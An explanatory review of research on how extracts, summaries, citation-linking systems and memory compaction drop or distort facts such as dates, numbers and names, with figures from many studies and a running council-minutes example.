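An extract can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, examined 1,600 extracts that 16 systems had made from 100 news articles. One article described the thousands of pounds of trash that climbers leave on Mount Everest, then used "That's why" to introduce an Indian army team's plan to collect it. One extract left out the trash and put "That's why" directly after a sentence about most climbers failing to reach the summit, so their failure appeared to be the reason for the plan. Another extract joined fragments so that more than 200 climbers appeared to have died "to clean up the trash", when they had died trying to climb the peak.

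Zhang and colleagues found at least one problem in 30.3% of the extracts. The most common was a word such as "he" or "that" with no clear referent (15.4%), followed by a broken connection, such as an opening "But" with nothing before it (10.7%). Another 4.9% were misleading in other ways, such as a change in tone. Only two kinds of error made an extract imply something its source did not: a word that pointed to the wrong thing (3.9%) and a false connection between statements (1.1%).

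Those last two categories cover at most 5% of the extracts. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that about 30% of model-written summaries of articles from the same news collection were not entailed by their sources. Current models probably do much better. Even so, copying seems to prevent most outright falsehoods while leaving many ambiguities.

The system that copied an article's first three sentences had the fewest problems, since consecutive sentences usually keep their context. Replacing misleading references with the correct names can also help, but the text is then no longer verbatim. A program that did this fixed 16 of 28 cases. ALCE's snippets also had their references resolved, but answers based on them still had worse citations on ASQA than answers based on summaries.

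Quoted answers can fail in the same way. One question in Worledge and colleagues' study was who plays Jack's mother in the comedy *30 Rock*. The sources named Elaine Stritch, but the quoted answer gave only "she had a recurring role as Colleen Donaghy". In another case, GPT-4 quoted a statement about Indian property law that was one of the options in an exam question. Such misuse was rare, with three cases in 1,383 citations, but a reader who searched for the quoted words would find them and might not check further.

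### Names without the text that explains them

Referential dangling, in which an extract keeps a statement but loses the text needed to interpret it, can happen even when there is room for both. Suppose that a resident asks who must review the flood barriers' safety, and an extractor can keep two of these three invented sentences:

| Sentence | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| She must complete a safety review before work on the barriers starts. | 0.9 |
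| The council approved £2.4 million for the barriers. | 0.7 |
| The engineer Helen Marsh joined the meeting at 7 p.m. | 0.2 |

The extractor keeps the two highest-scoring sentences, so the answering model gets no sentence that identifies "she." The first and third sentences would have answered the question in about the same space. *Relevant but Incomplete* proves that choosing sentences to maximize the total of their individual scores cannot guarantee that sentences which depend on each other stay together.

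The failure was common in all six compressors that the paper compared on 184 HotpotQA questions. When each kept 30% of the text, the failure rate ranged from 32% for Beaver, which selects whole chunks, to 60% for LongLLMLingua, which deletes words. The compressors often failed on different questions. At least one failed this way on 95% of the questions, but all six did on only 5%. In a larger HotpotQA sample, increasing the share of text kept from 20% to 70% cut Beaver's failure rate from 54% to 6%.

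Accuracy depends more on whether the needed paragraphs are present than on how much text the model gets. On the HotpotQA questions where Beaver had lost a connecting paragraph, Qwen3-8B got 28.7% right. Putting the paragraph back and removing at least as much irrelevant text raised this to 57.5%. A strong model can sometimes make up for missing text, but not always. GPT-5.5 scored 91.3% on a set of HotpotQA questions both with and without the missing paragraphs, perhaps because it already knew many of the facts. But on affected questions from MuSiQue, a harder set, it scored 77.5% from Beaver's text and 86.3% when both supporting paragraphs were present.

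That repair relied on human labels showing which paragraph was needed. An automatic version, which reinserted the three sentences that a classifier rated most useful, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 4.7 points. Reinserting random sentences raised it by 2.0 points, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. EXIT and EffComp, which were not among the six compressors, may do better because EXIT evaluates each sentence in the context of its document and EffComp's training rewards keeping connecting sentences.

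### Keeping only some passages as text

*SARA* (Jin, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is designed to protect names and numbers without keeping everything verbatim. It ranks the retrieved passages and gives the answering model the top few as ordinary text. It splits the rest into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that takes up the space of one token. During training, the model learns to reconstruct the original text from these vectors, and then to answer questions from a mixture of text and vectors.

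The reconstructions show what a vector loses. One source sentence introduced a "hierarchical intent annotation scheme" that could extend to "non-collaborative dialog tasks". The text decoded from its vector described a hierarchical annotation scheme for "different tasks". The decoded text kept the general idea but omitted intent and non-collaborative dialog, the two details that distinguished this scheme from others.

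With one of ten passages kept as text and the rest as vectors, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 38.5. It rose to 41.6 with eight passages as text, then fell slightly with nine. In one example, the model could name only one dataset when every passage was a vector, but answered accurately when five were text. The vectors were still useful, since removing them lowered the TriviaQA score by 5.6 points.

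SARA chooses which passages to keep by their relevance and by how much they add to the others, not by whether they contain figures, so an important date in a low-ranked passage can be lost. Citing that passage would also raise the same problem as citing a page the model had read only in summary. Jin and colleagues did not score citations.

### The cost of reading everything

Reading the whole source avoids all of these selection errors and costs little for a single question. Five Wikipedia pages of the average length in Ross and colleagues' experiment total about 19,000 tokens, which would cost about 6 cents to read at an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens.

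A research agent that keeps every page in its context can cost far more. If it opens 40 such pages, one per step, it processes about 3.2 million tokens of page text in total, which costs about $9.50 at the same assumed price, before any discount for repeated text. Reading each page only once would cost about 46 cents.

Extraction doesn't always reduce computation. With an 8-billion-parameter answering model, EXIT and the model together used about three times as many operations as the model alone used on the full documents. EXIT was slightly faster only because it could do much of this work in parallel. With a 70-billion-parameter model, EXIT saved much more time, reducing the average from 8.4 seconds per question to 3.5.

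A model may also use full text poorly, since both Llama models answered more accurately from EXIT's extracts. But a model that overlooks a condition in the full minutes can still find it by rereading them, while a system whose extractor removed the condition has to go back to the source.

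## The case for summaries that keep links to their sources

A system that has shortened a source can find the original passage again only if it recorded where each part of the shorter text came from. Supporters of source links argue that losing this record does more harm than rewriting does. If a summary turns £2.4 million into £24 million, a reader who can open the original sentence will catch the mistake in seconds, but one who has only the names of five documents probably won't look. On this view, a system may summarise freely as long as every claim has a link that readers can open and check.

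### Choosing the source text before writing

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, had a model pick its evidence before it wrote anything. The method has three steps:

1. The model copies relevant spans from the documents. A program searches for each span in its document and discards any that it can't find.
2. The model sorts the spans into groups, one for each sentence it plans to write.
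3. The model writes one sentence at a time, using that sentence's spans and the sentences it has already written.

The spans behind a sentence then serve as its citation. Slobodkin and colleagues tested a version that merges the last two steps, using the early 2024 version of Google's Gemini. They compared it with an ALCE-style prompt, which made Gemini cite whole documents. In long answers to questions, the merged version cited 48 tokens of text per sentence, compared with 2,153 for the ALCE-style prompt, and checking time fell from 59 seconds to 35. Annotators judged 94.4% of its sentences fully supported, compared with 87.6% for the ALCE-style answers.

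In summaries of several news articles, checking time fell from 47 seconds to 22, but support also fell, from 89.3% to 79.9%. This loss is less serious than it looks, because a whole document is more likely than a short span to support whatever the model writes. Of 109 sentences that annotators marked unsupported, about 42% were partly supported, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the one next to it.

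Planning seems to help less when the plan contains no source text. In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan its answer as a list of questions, each tied to a source passage. The share of cited sentences supported by their citations rose only from 72.6% to 74.4%.

### Linking every claim to a quotation

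*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes CAMS, a system that breaks the sources into claims and builds a summary from those claims. For each document, a model lists short claims that make sense by themselves and copies a quotation to back each one. Models are bad at counting positions in a text, so a program locates the quotations. It drops the claims whose quotations it can't find, which are about 3% of the total.

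CAMS then merges claims that state the same fact in different documents and keeps the positions of all their quotations. It selects the most important claims, and a model rewrites them as prose, ending each sentence with the identifiers of the claims used. Finally, a checker tests whether the linked text supports every part of each sentence. CAMS tries to repair any sentence that fails, and deletes it if two repairs don't work.

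This design guarantees that every sentence leads to a real passage, however badly the models perform, but not that the passage supports the sentence. Guan distinguishes between the two and points out that the guarantee is easy to provide, since any system can do so by requiring identifiers and storing their positions.

Guan compared CAMS with Attribute First and with an ordinary summary that cited passages. All three methods used Claude Opus 4.8, and three annotators judged 255 claims from each.

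| System | Cited tokens per claim | Claims fully supported | Time to check a claim | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary with citations | 95 | 68% | 31 s | 1 |
| Attribute First | 34 | 82% | 14 s | 2.5 |
| CAMS | 22 | 89% | 9 s | 8 |

Most of the time saved came from citing spans instead of passages, which Attribute First also does. CAMS's further gain may only reflect its shorter citations. CAMS took 75 seconds to produce a summary, compared with 10 for the ordinary one. This extra machine time exceeds the time the reader saves unless the reader checks at least about three claims. The extra time is reasonable for a legal or medical review, but not for a summary that most people will skim.

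A cheaper design links each shortened passage, rather than each claim, to its source. In *Submodular Evidence Selection for Grounded Answer Generation in TREC RAG 2025*, Li and Yu describe a system they entered in TREC, an annual evaluation of search technology. It selects 24 passages for each topic, and GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini condense each into an "evidence card" of at most 55 words that keeps a reference to the passage. A larger model then writes six to ten sentences, each of which must cite at least one card.

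The answers scored 0.35 for fully covering essential facts, compared with 0.18 for a system that copied up to two sentences per passage. After a model polished the wording of both sets of answers, the copying system had better citation support, 0.84 to 0.69. However, the two support scores cover different topics, and the copying system assembled its answers by simple rules, so these results are weak evidence about cards and extracts themselves.

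### Finding the support afterwards

*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets readers choose what to check by highlighting part of a finished text. A model rewrites the highlighted words as a claim that makes sense alone, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers". A model then copies out the source spans that support the claim. This works even if the system that wrote the text kept no links to its sources.

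For news summaries without citations, the method cut the text a reader had to check from about 1,680 words to 32, not counting common words such as "the". But in a small sample that Hirsch and colleagues checked by hand, the spans supported only 39% of facts in summaries and 60% in long answers. The full documents supported about 91% in both cases, so most of the failures came from the search for evidence rather than from invented facts. The spans often left out the wider subject. In one example, they covered several "issues" that a summary mentioned but didn't show that these concerned the Supreme Court.

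Guan also tried adding links after writing, with the same claims and the same rewriting model. Citation precision was 79%, compared with 84% when the links came first. The larger difference was that 11% of sentences had no link.

### Exact positions in the supplied text

Developers who build on Claude can use Anthropic's Citations feature to link claims to their sources, without designing their own system. According to the feature's documentation, *Citations*, it splits each document into sentences, and Claude indicates which ones support each claim. The feature returns the cited text with its character positions, or with page numbers for a PDF. Anthropic states that these citations never point to a document or location that the developer did not supply.

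Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most developers' own methods. Endex, a customer that builds tools for financial firms, said it had cut invented sources and formatting problems from 10% to 0%. Endex's figure doesn't measure how often a real passage supports the claim that cites it.

The positions refer to whatever text the developer supplies. If that text is a summary of the council's minutes, the feature returns an exact position in the summary, which doesn't help a resident find the passage in the minutes. A system that summarises first would need its own record of which source sentences each summary sentence is based on. The feature makes this fairly easy, because developers can divide a document into blocks of their choice and could make each summary sentence a block.

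### Links that lead to the wrong text

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested research agents built on 14 models. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims that cited them, depending on the model. The test may have been somewhat harsh, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Even so, a working link to a relevant page is poor evidence that a claim is true.

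Links to short quotations can fail too. In CAMS, about 10% of claims went beyond what their quotation supported, and filtering reduced this to 6%. In 4% of cases, the program matched a quotation to the wrong place in a document where the same words appeared more than once. The most common error, in 12% of claims, occurred when the model tried to make a claim self-contained and filled in the wrong name, time or place.

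Errors of this last kind are hard for a reader to catch. Suppose the minutes contain the sentence "She must complete a safety review", and a model rewrites it as "The mayor must complete a safety review". The link leads to the right sentence, but that sentence doesn't identify "she", so the reader has to check the surrounding text to learn that "she" is Helen Marsh, not the mayor.

### Claims drawn from several sources

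A summary sentence often combines facts from several documents, or states a fact that several documents report. To test the second case, Guan used 450 facts that at least two documents supported. CAMS found 64% of the supporting sources, compared with 38% for Attribute First, and its links were also more precise (75% versus 61%). Adding a second document to every citation, whether or not it was relevant, found 57% of the sources but reduced precision to 55%. When Guan switched off the merging of equivalent claims, CAMS found only 31% of the sources.

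Merging claims is risky because a program that measures similarity will rate "30 killed" and "47 killed" as almost identical. CAMS therefore merges two claims only if each entails the other. Without this check, the precision of its merges fell from 90% to 71%.

CAMS also looks for contradictions, so that the summary can report both sides. On a set of 245 news stories, it reported 61% of the conflicts between sources, compared with 22% for Attribute First and 18% for the ordinary summary. In one case, a drug company blamed an impurity on an outside supplier, while government investigators traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. The ordinary summary mentioned only the supplier. A reader who checked the citation would have found that the source supported the summary's claim, but would not have learned what the investigators found.

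### Summaries built from summaries

Links are harder to maintain when a system summarises its own summaries. *RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) does this to help models answer questions about long texts. A program cuts the text into pieces of about 100 tokens and groups pieces on similar subjects, even if they are far apart. GPT-3.5 then summarises each group. Both steps are repeated on the summaries until no further grouping is possible, which produces a tree of summaries. *DTCRS* (2026), a newer method for building such trees, still uses RAPTOR as a point of comparison.

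A search in RAPTOR covers the original passages and every level of summary. It can retrieve a high-level summary for a question about a book's theme and an original passage for a question about a date. So a detail that the summaries omit is still available, as long as the search finds the right passage.

Claims from high-level summaries are harder to check. If each summary covered six items, a claim three levels up could come from any of 216 pieces, or about 21,600 tokens, and linking to all of them would be little better than linking to the whole document. Links between individual claims would narrow this down, but their errors would accumulate. If 90% of the links at each level were correct, only about 73% of three-link chains would be fully correct.

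Sarthi and colleagues found minor invented details in about 4% of RAPTOR's summaries, and report that these did not spread to higher levels or noticeably affect the answers. That is reassuring about false statements, but the 4% figure does not cover omissions, which could build up with each round of summarising.

Microsoft's GraphRAG also relies on layers of summaries. A model lists the people, organisations and other things in the documents and the relationships between them. A program groups related items, and a model summarises each group. To answer a broad question, the system writes partial answers from these summaries and combines them, so information from a document can be rewritten several times before it reaches the final answer.

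### What a link can't restore

Suppose the summary "The council approved funding for flood barriers" links to its source sentence in the minutes, which also gives the amount, the date and the safety review condition. A reader who opens the link will see these details, but the answer will still lack them because the answering model read only the summary. If the clerk had put the condition in a separate sentence, the reader might miss it too. The linked sentence would confirm that the council approved the money, so the reader would have no reason to look further.

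The links connect claims to their sources, so a fact that isn't turned into a claim has no link. CAMS's first step captured 81% of the important facts found in human-written summaries of the same articles, so about a fifth were missing before the system linked anything.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, tested directly whether links make up for omissions. Their system, TierMem, stores long conversations as short summaries, each linked to the full text it came from. In one example, a summary reduces "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", which is too vague to answer the user's later question about whether a snack is safe. A small trained model, the router, checks whether the summaries that match a question are sufficient to answer it. If they aren't, the system opens the linked text and, if necessary, searches further.

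On 1,540 questions, with GPT-4.1-mini writing the answers, accuracy was 75.5% from summaries alone and 87.3% from the full text. TierMem, which answers some questions from summaries and goes back to the full text for others, reached 85.1% with about half the input of the full-text version. Zhu and colleagues then removed the links between summaries and sources, so the system had to search the whole conversation whenever it needed more detail. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.5% on the questions for which it went back to the full text, and did not change on those it answered from summaries.

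The system also has to detect when something is missing, and the router caught only 72% of the questions that needed the full text. Zhu and colleagues break down the questions that summaries alone got wrong in two ways, and the router wrongly relied on the summaries for 25% of them in one breakdown and 34% in the other. Matching keywords often caused these errors. The router would probably go back to the minutes for a question about the cost of the flood barriers, because the summary contains no figure. But if a resident asked whether the council had approved the barriers, the summary would seem to answer the question, and the system would say yes without mentioning the safety review.

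When TierMem reopens a text, it can save what it finds as a new summary entry with its own link. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same questions three times, the number answered from summaries rose from 932 to 1,245, while overall accuracy barely changed (85.1% to 84.5%). Repeating the same questions is the most favourable test for this feature, since the system saves exactly the details it will need again.

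A system can reopen a source only if it has kept it. *EMBER* (Li, Banerjee and Che, 2026) studies an agent that can keep only a fixed amount of text from a long history and must choose that text before it knows the question. EMBER stores verbatim excerpts, each with search terms that help the agent find it later. Training rewards the model that picks the excerpts for preserving evidence only to the extent that the final answer is right.

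Li and colleagues tested EMBER on 500 questions about long chat histories, with its memory limited to 8,192 tokens. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose the excerpts to keep, and GPT-4o answered the questions. EMBER's F1 score was 0.30, compared with 0.12 for a memory made only of summaries and 0.36 for a search of the full history. EMBER kept only 32% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, though nearly all of what it kept reached GPT-4o. When Li and colleagues filled the same space with evidence that people had labelled as necessary, almost all of it fitted and the score rose to 0.45. Since the limit left enough room, most of the loss came from choosing the excerpts before anyone had asked a question.

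## Are dates, numbers and names the first facts lost?

The evidence doesn't show that summaries lose facts in a fixed order, even though exact details are obvious candidates to drop when a summary is written before anyone knows which facts a question will need. In one 2026 experiment dates survived least often of all the facts counted, and in another a date survived best. The instructions, the number of times a fact appears in the source and the space available in the summary explain these results better than whether the fact is a date, a number or a name.

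### Why exact values are fragile

A reader can rebuild much of ordinary prose from its gist. A resident who reads "the council approved funding for flood barriers" can infer that the council met, that someone proposed the barriers and that the town sometimes floods, but not whether the amount was £240,000, £2.4 million or £24 million.

Rewording also introduces errors into values more easily than into other words. A summary can safely replace "approved" with "agreed to pay for", but changing £2.4 million to £2.5 million makes it false, even though the new figure is only 4% too high. Writing "more than £2 million" avoids the error, but the resident still lacks the figure.

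Exact values are also hard to shorten. A summary can reduce a page of debate to one sentence, but a date still needs its day, month and year. And a document may state an amount only once but repeat the names of its main characters, so a summariser has more chances to pick up the names.

All this makes losses likely, but it doesn't show that dates, numbers and names are lost first. To show that, a study would have to count losses of several types of fact in the same summaries.

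### Dates in long conversations

Kyrkewood (2026), in *The Sleeping Agent*, made such a count on LoCoMo, a set of ten long dialogues with about 600 turns each. A program scored every session of a dialogue by how recent it was, how closely it resembled later conversation and how many names and numbers it contained. It kept the highest-scoring sessions word for word and discarded the lowest. Claude Haiku 4.5 condensed the sessions in between to at most five sentences each. The result had to fit into about 4,000 tokens, a quarter of the average dialogue.

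Haiku's instructions were to preserve facts about the speakers, causes, decisions and plans, and to discard small talk and repetition. They didn't mention dates. In Kyrkewood's example, a speaker called Caroline says she went to a support group on 7 May and spoke for about ten minutes. Haiku's summary kept her name, the group and how moving she had found it, but left out the date and the ten minutes.

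Kyrkewood then added one sentence, which ordered Haiku to preserve all specific dates, times, durations and ages verbatim, and counted again.

| Type of expression | Number in the dialogues | Survived word for word, original instructions | Survived word for word, added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time expressions | 952 | 3.05% | 62.39% |
| Names | 7,559 | 8.03% | 8.22% |
| Events | 7,072 | 5.03% | 5.61% |

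Time expressions came last under the original instructions, but few expressions of any type survived, and a gap between 3% and 8% is weak evidence for a ranking. The count also misses paraphrases. If Haiku replaced "last Tuesday" with the correct calendar date, the summary would be more useful to a later reader, but the original expression would still count as lost. The more than 700 names per dialogue almost certainly include many mentions of the same few people, so a summary that names Caroline once can preserve her name and still lose most of its occurrences.

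Accuracy on questions is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the exact wording. With the original instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 15.6% of the 315 "when" questions from the shortened dialogues, compared with 45.9% of questions about other single facts. Kyrkewood also tried keeping only the first session and the most recent text, with no summary. That gave 13.7% on "when" questions and 17.0% on the other single facts. Ordinary summaries were therefore far better than truncation for the other single facts but hardly better for dates.

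With the added sentence, accuracy on "when" questions rose to 47.0%, with gains in all ten dialogues. The shortened text grew by only about 3%, and accuracy on other questions did not fall. Most of the missing dates, then, had been lost because the instructions did not mention them. Some of the loss remained, since Sonnet answered 74.5% of "when" questions correctly from the complete dialogues, although Kyrkewood ran that comparison on only two of the ten.

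Summaries of dialogue may be unusually likely to lose dates. People mention dates in passing and often relative to the day of the conversation, whereas council minutes and court filings usually have the date at the top.

### Dates and names in court records

Summaries of court records almost always keep one kind of date. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise 100 US civil rights cases, each with roughly 32,000 to 512,000 tokens of documents. A model compared these summaries with ones legal experts had already written, using a checklist of 26 items, including the filing date, the judge's name and the terms of any settlement. It scored each item from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match).

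Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 12 models, scored 0.97 on the filing date and 0.80 on the judge's name, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on three settlement items. The top five models scored between 0.4 and 0.5 on the factual background of the case, the checklist item closest to its gist. The summaries therefore kept a date and a name better than the factual background, the opposite of what the fragility argument predicts.

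The contrast between filing dates and settlements is probably due to how often they occur and where they appear in the documents. The instructions can't explain it, because the prompt gave the models the whole checklist. Every case has exactly one filing date, but only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, which usually appeared near the end of the documents. A settlement can also have several terms, and a summary must include them all to earn full marks. Scores based on eight cases are rough, but the top five models all did badly on settlements.

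Some dates are also much harder to extract than others. Dou and colleagues had models extract the checklist items from the documents of 40 cases without writing a summary. Filing dates scored 0.96 with each of three methods. The dates of court decrees scored 0.39 to 0.42, and settlement dates 0.27 to 0.40. A court can issue several decrees in one case and later amend, suspend or end each of them, so the decree item may require several dates scattered over hundreds of pages. If models struggle to find these dates when that is their only task, a summariser is unlikely to do better.

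These scores measure agreement with an expert's choices, so a date that both summaries omit doesn't lower the model's score. By this measure, longer cases led to more omissions. Gemini's recall, the share of the experts' checklist facts that its summaries included, fell from 63.6% for the shortest cases to 47.9% for the longest. Its precision, the share of its own checklist facts that matched the experts', rose from 63.4% to 68.1%. For the longest cases, Gemini's summaries averaged 560 words and the experts' averaged 1,339.

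Much of the information missing from the summaries could be found in the source documents. When Dou and colleagues had a model work through the documents in pieces and update the checklist as it went, recall was 28 points higher on average than in the top five models' summaries, and 37 points higher for settlements. The model also filled in many items the experts had left blank.

### How many numbers fit in a summary

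Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested whether numbers survive much heavier compression. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented drug measurements, each stating how strongly a numbered compound binds to a numbered target. With the whole list in its context, Claude answered every test question correctly. Claude then summarised the list, cutting it from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, a compression ratio of 36.7. When asked for 20 randomly chosen measurements, Claude gave eight correctly from the summary and replied that it did not have the other 12.

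Zahn and Chana conclude that summarising destroys 60% of the facts. With 20 questions and a single random draw, the true figure could be anywhere between about 36% and 81%, and the length of the summary suggests that it was higher still. The summary had room for 1.5 characters per measurement. A value such as 47.3 takes four characters, and an entry must also identify the compound and the target to be useful. Even in a format as bare as "42/17 47.3;", which takes 11 characters, the summary could hold only about 270 measurements, or 14% of the list. If the summary had kept 14%, a random sample of 20 measurements would include eight or more of those kept about once in 300 tries. Either the summary was longer than Zahn and Chana describe, or the 20 questions did not represent the list.

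Their comparison of four models shows the share of questions each model answered correctly after compression, and those results also fit poorly with a 60% loss.

| Compression ratio | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| 10 | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Sonnet 4.5 got nothing right at a ratio of 5 but 40% right at a ratio of 36.7, and GPT-5.4 did better at a ratio of 5 than at 2. Small samples and run-to-run variation in the summaries could explain such erratic results, so the individual cells are not very reliable.

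The top row is still informative. The original entries averaged about 55 characters. If this test used similar entries, halving the text left about 28 characters for each, more than twice what the bare format needs. At that ratio, Opus kept most of the facts, but the other three models lost at least three-quarters of them, perhaps because they described general patterns in prose when a compact table would have kept nearly everything. Beyond a ratio of about 5, even a compact table can't fit every value, so any model must drop some.

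A list of 2,000 unrelated measurements is close to the worst possible material to summarize, because it has no gist and no repetition. Council minutes, by contrast, might contain 30 values in 20,000 characters of discussion. A summary a tenth of that length would have about 67 characters for each value, enough to include them all with a few words of context. The compression ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to how many values a summary will keep, because their density in the source matters at least as much.

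### Three rounds of compaction

Long-running agents may summarise their earlier work several times. Zahn and Chana put 20 project decisions into an 88-turn conversation of 23,000 characters, stating each decision once. Many included an unusual exact value, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the normal three, or a response time of 73 milliseconds instead of the normal 100. Claude summarised the conversation, more work followed, and Claude then summarised the summary. The results below are averages over five runs.

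| Rounds of compaction | Total compression ratio | Decisions kept correctly | Kept in part | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17 | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31 | 46% | 1% | 53% |

The first round lost no decision outright. At a ratio of 9, the summary still had well over 100 characters per decision, far more than in the drug test. The second round kept only about two-thirds of the decisions that had reached it intact, and the third about three-quarters. A summariser in a later round can't tell which of the remaining details someone once considered important, and it can't check the original wording.

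Claude also handled the gaps differently in the two experiments. When asked for a missing drug measurement, it admitted that it didn't have one. Zahn and Chana report that after losing a project decision, it confidently used the usual default. A direct question exposes a missing value, but an ordinary programming task doesn't prompt a model to check whether the retry limit was unusual. Unexpected values are therefore the most dangerous ones to lose in a cited answer, because a reader would find the default plausible too.

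Zahn and Chana propose storing such facts in a database outside the context, and that method scored 100% in both tests. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since the database held every fact in full and had no length limit.

### Numbers compared with the words around them

A summary has fewer numbers than its source partly because it is shorter, so testing whether numbers are lost first requires comparing the share of numbers kept with the share of words kept. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (Cao, Raman and colleagues, 2024) provides the figures for 1,000 annual reports by US companies. The study used the section in which managers discuss the year's results, which averages about 17,500 words and nearly 490 numbers, not counting dates. The models tested are now old, but the comparison is still useful.

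| | Words | Numbers | Numbers per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report section | about 17,500 | about 490 | 2.8 |
| Claude 2.1 summary | 230 | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 summary | 422 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Whether numbers were lost first depended on the model. Given the same kind of report and the same plain request to summarise it, Claude 2.1 was more likely to keep numbers than other words, while GPT-4 was less likely to.

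Both models made little use of tables. About 62% of the numbers appeared only in tables, and Claude 2.1 used roughly 0.3% of these, compared with 3.4% of the numbers that appeared only in the text and 6.6% of those that appeared in both. Repeating numbers may have made the summaries more likely to include them, although companies presumably also repeat the figures that matter most.

Asking for numbers helped with these reports, as asking for dates did with the dialogues. When Cao and colleagues told GPT-4 to include specific values and figures from the tables, the average rose from 5.8 numbers per summary to 18.9, which is still less than 4% of the numbers in the report. A reader who wants a particular figure will usually not find it in a summary this short, even if the model tends to include numbers.

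### What human experts leave out

People who write summaries for a living also drop exact values. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, compared 2.9 million sentences from the notes on 5,000 hospital admissions with the summaries that clinicians had written of the same admissions. GPT-5-mini sorted the sentences into three groups:

- 5.9% stated something that the clinician's summary also stated.
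- 30.5% supported a statement in the summary but added a value, a time or a method that the summary left out.
- 63.5% had no counterpart in the summary.

For every sentence whose content the clinicians kept, about five others lost a specific detail. This ratio is rough because hospital notes repeat information and GPT-5-mini's labels agreed only moderately with those of two clinicians who checked a sample.

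Most of these omissions are reasonable. A colleague who takes over a patient needs to know that the fever came down, but rarely needs every temperature reading. A model that imitates such summaries will also drop values that their readers rarely need. This becomes a problem when a system uses a general-purpose summary to answer a question about one reading.

Other omissions do matter to the general reader. Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized 25 admissions. Lin and colleagues' program flagged facts missing from the summaries, and two clinicians reviewed up to ten of these per summary. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 facts per summary as clinically meaningful.

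### Values that change

A changed value is worse for the reader than a missing one, because the reader can mistake it for the correct answer. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, point out that readers may not notice an invented quantity unless it is wildly wrong. One of their example news articles described a new volcanic eruption and mentioned that an earlier one, in 2014, had killed more than a dozen people. The machine summary gave the new eruption a death toll of at least 11.

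A summary can also copy a number exactly and still get the fact wrong. Another article reported that a tax on insurance would rise from 6% to 9.5%, but one summary reported that insurance premiums would rise by 9.5%.

Training in effect rewarded the systems of 2020 for inventing figures. They learned from BBC articles, with each article's opening sentence as the target summary and the rest as the text to summarise. About 55% of the articles and summaries in this collection involved a quantity, but fewer than 16% of the test summaries contained one that also appeared in the remaining text. Current models learn to summarise in other ways, so these examples are better evidence of the kinds of error than of how often they occur today.

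By 2024 the error rate was low but not negligible. Cao and colleagues checked by hand every number in each model's summaries of 20 financial reports. They judged 6.5% of the numbers wrong for Claude 2.0, 4.0% for Claude 2.1 and 5.7% for GPT-4, although their breakdown by type of error adds up to only 4.9% for both Claude 2.0 and GPT-4. The most common error was attaching a real number to the wrong thing, which affected 1.6 to 3.3% of all numbers. Less than 1% were purely invented. In one case, a model added loans of $300 million and $250 million and reported $600 million. With nearly 12 numbers in each summary, Claude 2.1's 4% error rate would mean about one wrong number in every two summaries.

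Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are patchier, but most suggest that omission is now the more common failure. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which clinicians reviewed 147 machine-written chart summaries and flagged 46 omissions but only five unsupported statements. They also cite a more even result, in which 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements. None of the 20 answers in Zahn and Chana's drug test was wrong, but a sample that small could easily miss an error rate of several per cent.

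An overall accuracy score can hide wrong numbers. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, scored names, relations and quantities separately and found that the three scores were only weakly correlated over 800 articles, with an average correlation of 0.15. Correct names in a summary are therefore little evidence that its figures are correct. The summaries came from older systems such as BART and T5, and some contained errors that Katwe and colleagues had planted, so the correlation may be different for current models. Their method also accepts any number within 5% of the original, which allows for sensible rounding but would also accept £2.5 million in place of £2.4 million, which a resident who checked the minutes would call an error.

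Dropping a number can also change the claim that remains. If a study found that a drug lowered blood pressure in 48 patients, shortening this to "the drug lowers blood pressure" makes the claim broader. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such broader claims in 4,900 summaries by ten models. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B stated broader conclusions than the original texts in 26 to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. Every figure in an overgeneralised summary may be correct, so checking only the numbers would miss the problem.

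### Central and peripheral names

Names ought to survive better than values, since it is hard to describe an event without saying who took part. The judge's name scored well in the court summaries, and names scored slightly better than the other two types in Kyrkewood's dialogues. But these are mostly the names of central people. Related court cases, which the GAVEL checklist identifies by their case numbers, scored below 0.2 with all five top models. In the flood-barrier example, any summary of the council's minutes would probably mention the council, but Helen Marsh, whom the minutes mention once, could easily be left out.

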